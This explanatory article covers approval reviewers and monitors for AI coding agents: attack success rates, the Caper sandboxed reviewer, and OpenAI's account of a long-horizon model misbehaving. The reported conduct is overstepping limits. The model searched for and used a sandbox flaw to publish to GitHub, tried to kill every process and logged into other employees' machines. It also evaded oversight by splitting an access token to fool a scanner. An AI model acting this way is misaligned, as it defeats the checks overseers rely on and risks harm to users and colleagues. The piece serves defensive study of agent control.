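| Share of attacks that succeeded | Without the reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, average of recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

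Anthropic emphasises the right-hand column, but most of the difference between the products existed without any reviewer. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack unaided, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review blocked about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so the test provides more evidence for OpenAI's reviewer than for Anthropic's. The testers used their own browser connection instead of the companies' products, which have extra safeguards. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

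A team at Singapore Management University has examined a weakness that better judgement alone can't fix. A user might ask an agent to remove old build files and compile the program again. The agent proposes the standard command, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project the command removes only the build files, while in another it removes the source code and its whole history. A reviewer that sees only the command can't distinguish the two cases. Auto mode's reviewing model has this problem whenever the harmful instructions were already in the project, because it doesn't see the files that the agent reads.

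*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a reviewer that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command without network access, and holds back the output. It then gives a model a short report of the command's effects, such as which files it deleted and whether it read any passwords or tried to connect to the internet. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. If the model refuses, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

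The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems, including auto mode. In one set of tests, they hid the harm inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of 102 dangerous tasks, while the other systems allowed it in 35.3% to 94.1%. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. On 682 more varied tasks from another group, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and 14.8% to 21.2% with the others.

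These results don't measure Claude Code as Anthropic sells it, because the researchers used other companies' models for both the agent and the reviewer. They also designed the first set of tests to include the problem that Caper solves. But no reviewer model could detect an effect that is missing from its input. Running the command first also has limits, since nobody can take back an email or a payment. Caper avoids this by cutting off the network, so it can't try out an action whose purpose is to reach another system.

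### From single actions to whole sequences

A reviewer that sees every effect of a command may still miss the purpose of a series of commands. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this became a practical problem after OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of the sandbox, but this one often kept trying.

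In one test, the model's task was to find a faster way to train a small language model and post the results only on OpenAI's internal messaging system. The instructions for the public project it was working on were to submit results on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, found one and published its work. A reviewer at the sandbox boundary sees only requests to cross it, so it can't stop an agent that gets out through a flaw without making a request.

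In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in the text the scanner checked. Each step could look acceptable on its own, much as in Dhodapkar and Pishori's examples, but here the model had also learned from the first refusal what the scanner would block.

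The model said openly, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner. Codex's reviewer would see the comments to the user, while Anthropic's would not, though it might recognise the trick from the commands. Hiding a model's explanations from a reviewer prevents them from persuading it, but also hides admissions like this one. Anthropic therefore regards monitoring a model's reasoning as a complement to its reviewer.

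OpenAI suspended internal use of the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that checks the whole session for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. Unlike approval, the monitor can detect a workaround only after the agent has taken some of the steps, so it can prevent the remaining steps but can't undo earlier ones, such as a deletion.

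To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before and missed only cases of low severity, but it gives no numbers. The model also didn't always misbehave in the same way the second time, which makes the comparison less exact.

Some of the examples labelled low severity are still worrying. In one, the model tried to end every process it was allowed to end on the machine, and did no damage only because the command timed out. In another, it logged into the same user's other machines, and tried to log into some belonging to other employees, without a good reason. If OpenAI graded these cases by what happened rather than by what the model attempted, the monitor's misses may be more serious than they appear. OpenAI restored limited access to the model and reported no serious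 circumvention of its safeguards over the next several weeks.

Companies can also examine sequences of actions afterwards if they keep records. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's logs can include users' requests, approval decisions and the results of each action. When security software reports something unusual on an employee's computer, a separate AI system uses these logs to work out what the user and the agent were trying to do, and a security team reviews its analysis. This practice seems uncommon elsewhere. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, only 20% of developers said that they log or audit what their agents do.

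Responding to this kind of monitor is harder for the user than answering a normal approval request, because when it pauses a session, she may have to judge hours of work that she didn't watch. Some of the alarms were also false, because the first version of OpenAI's safeguards was deliberately cautious. OpenAI has since reduced unnecessary interruptions and made long sessions easier to inspect. It has not reported how often users continue a session that the monitor was right to pause.
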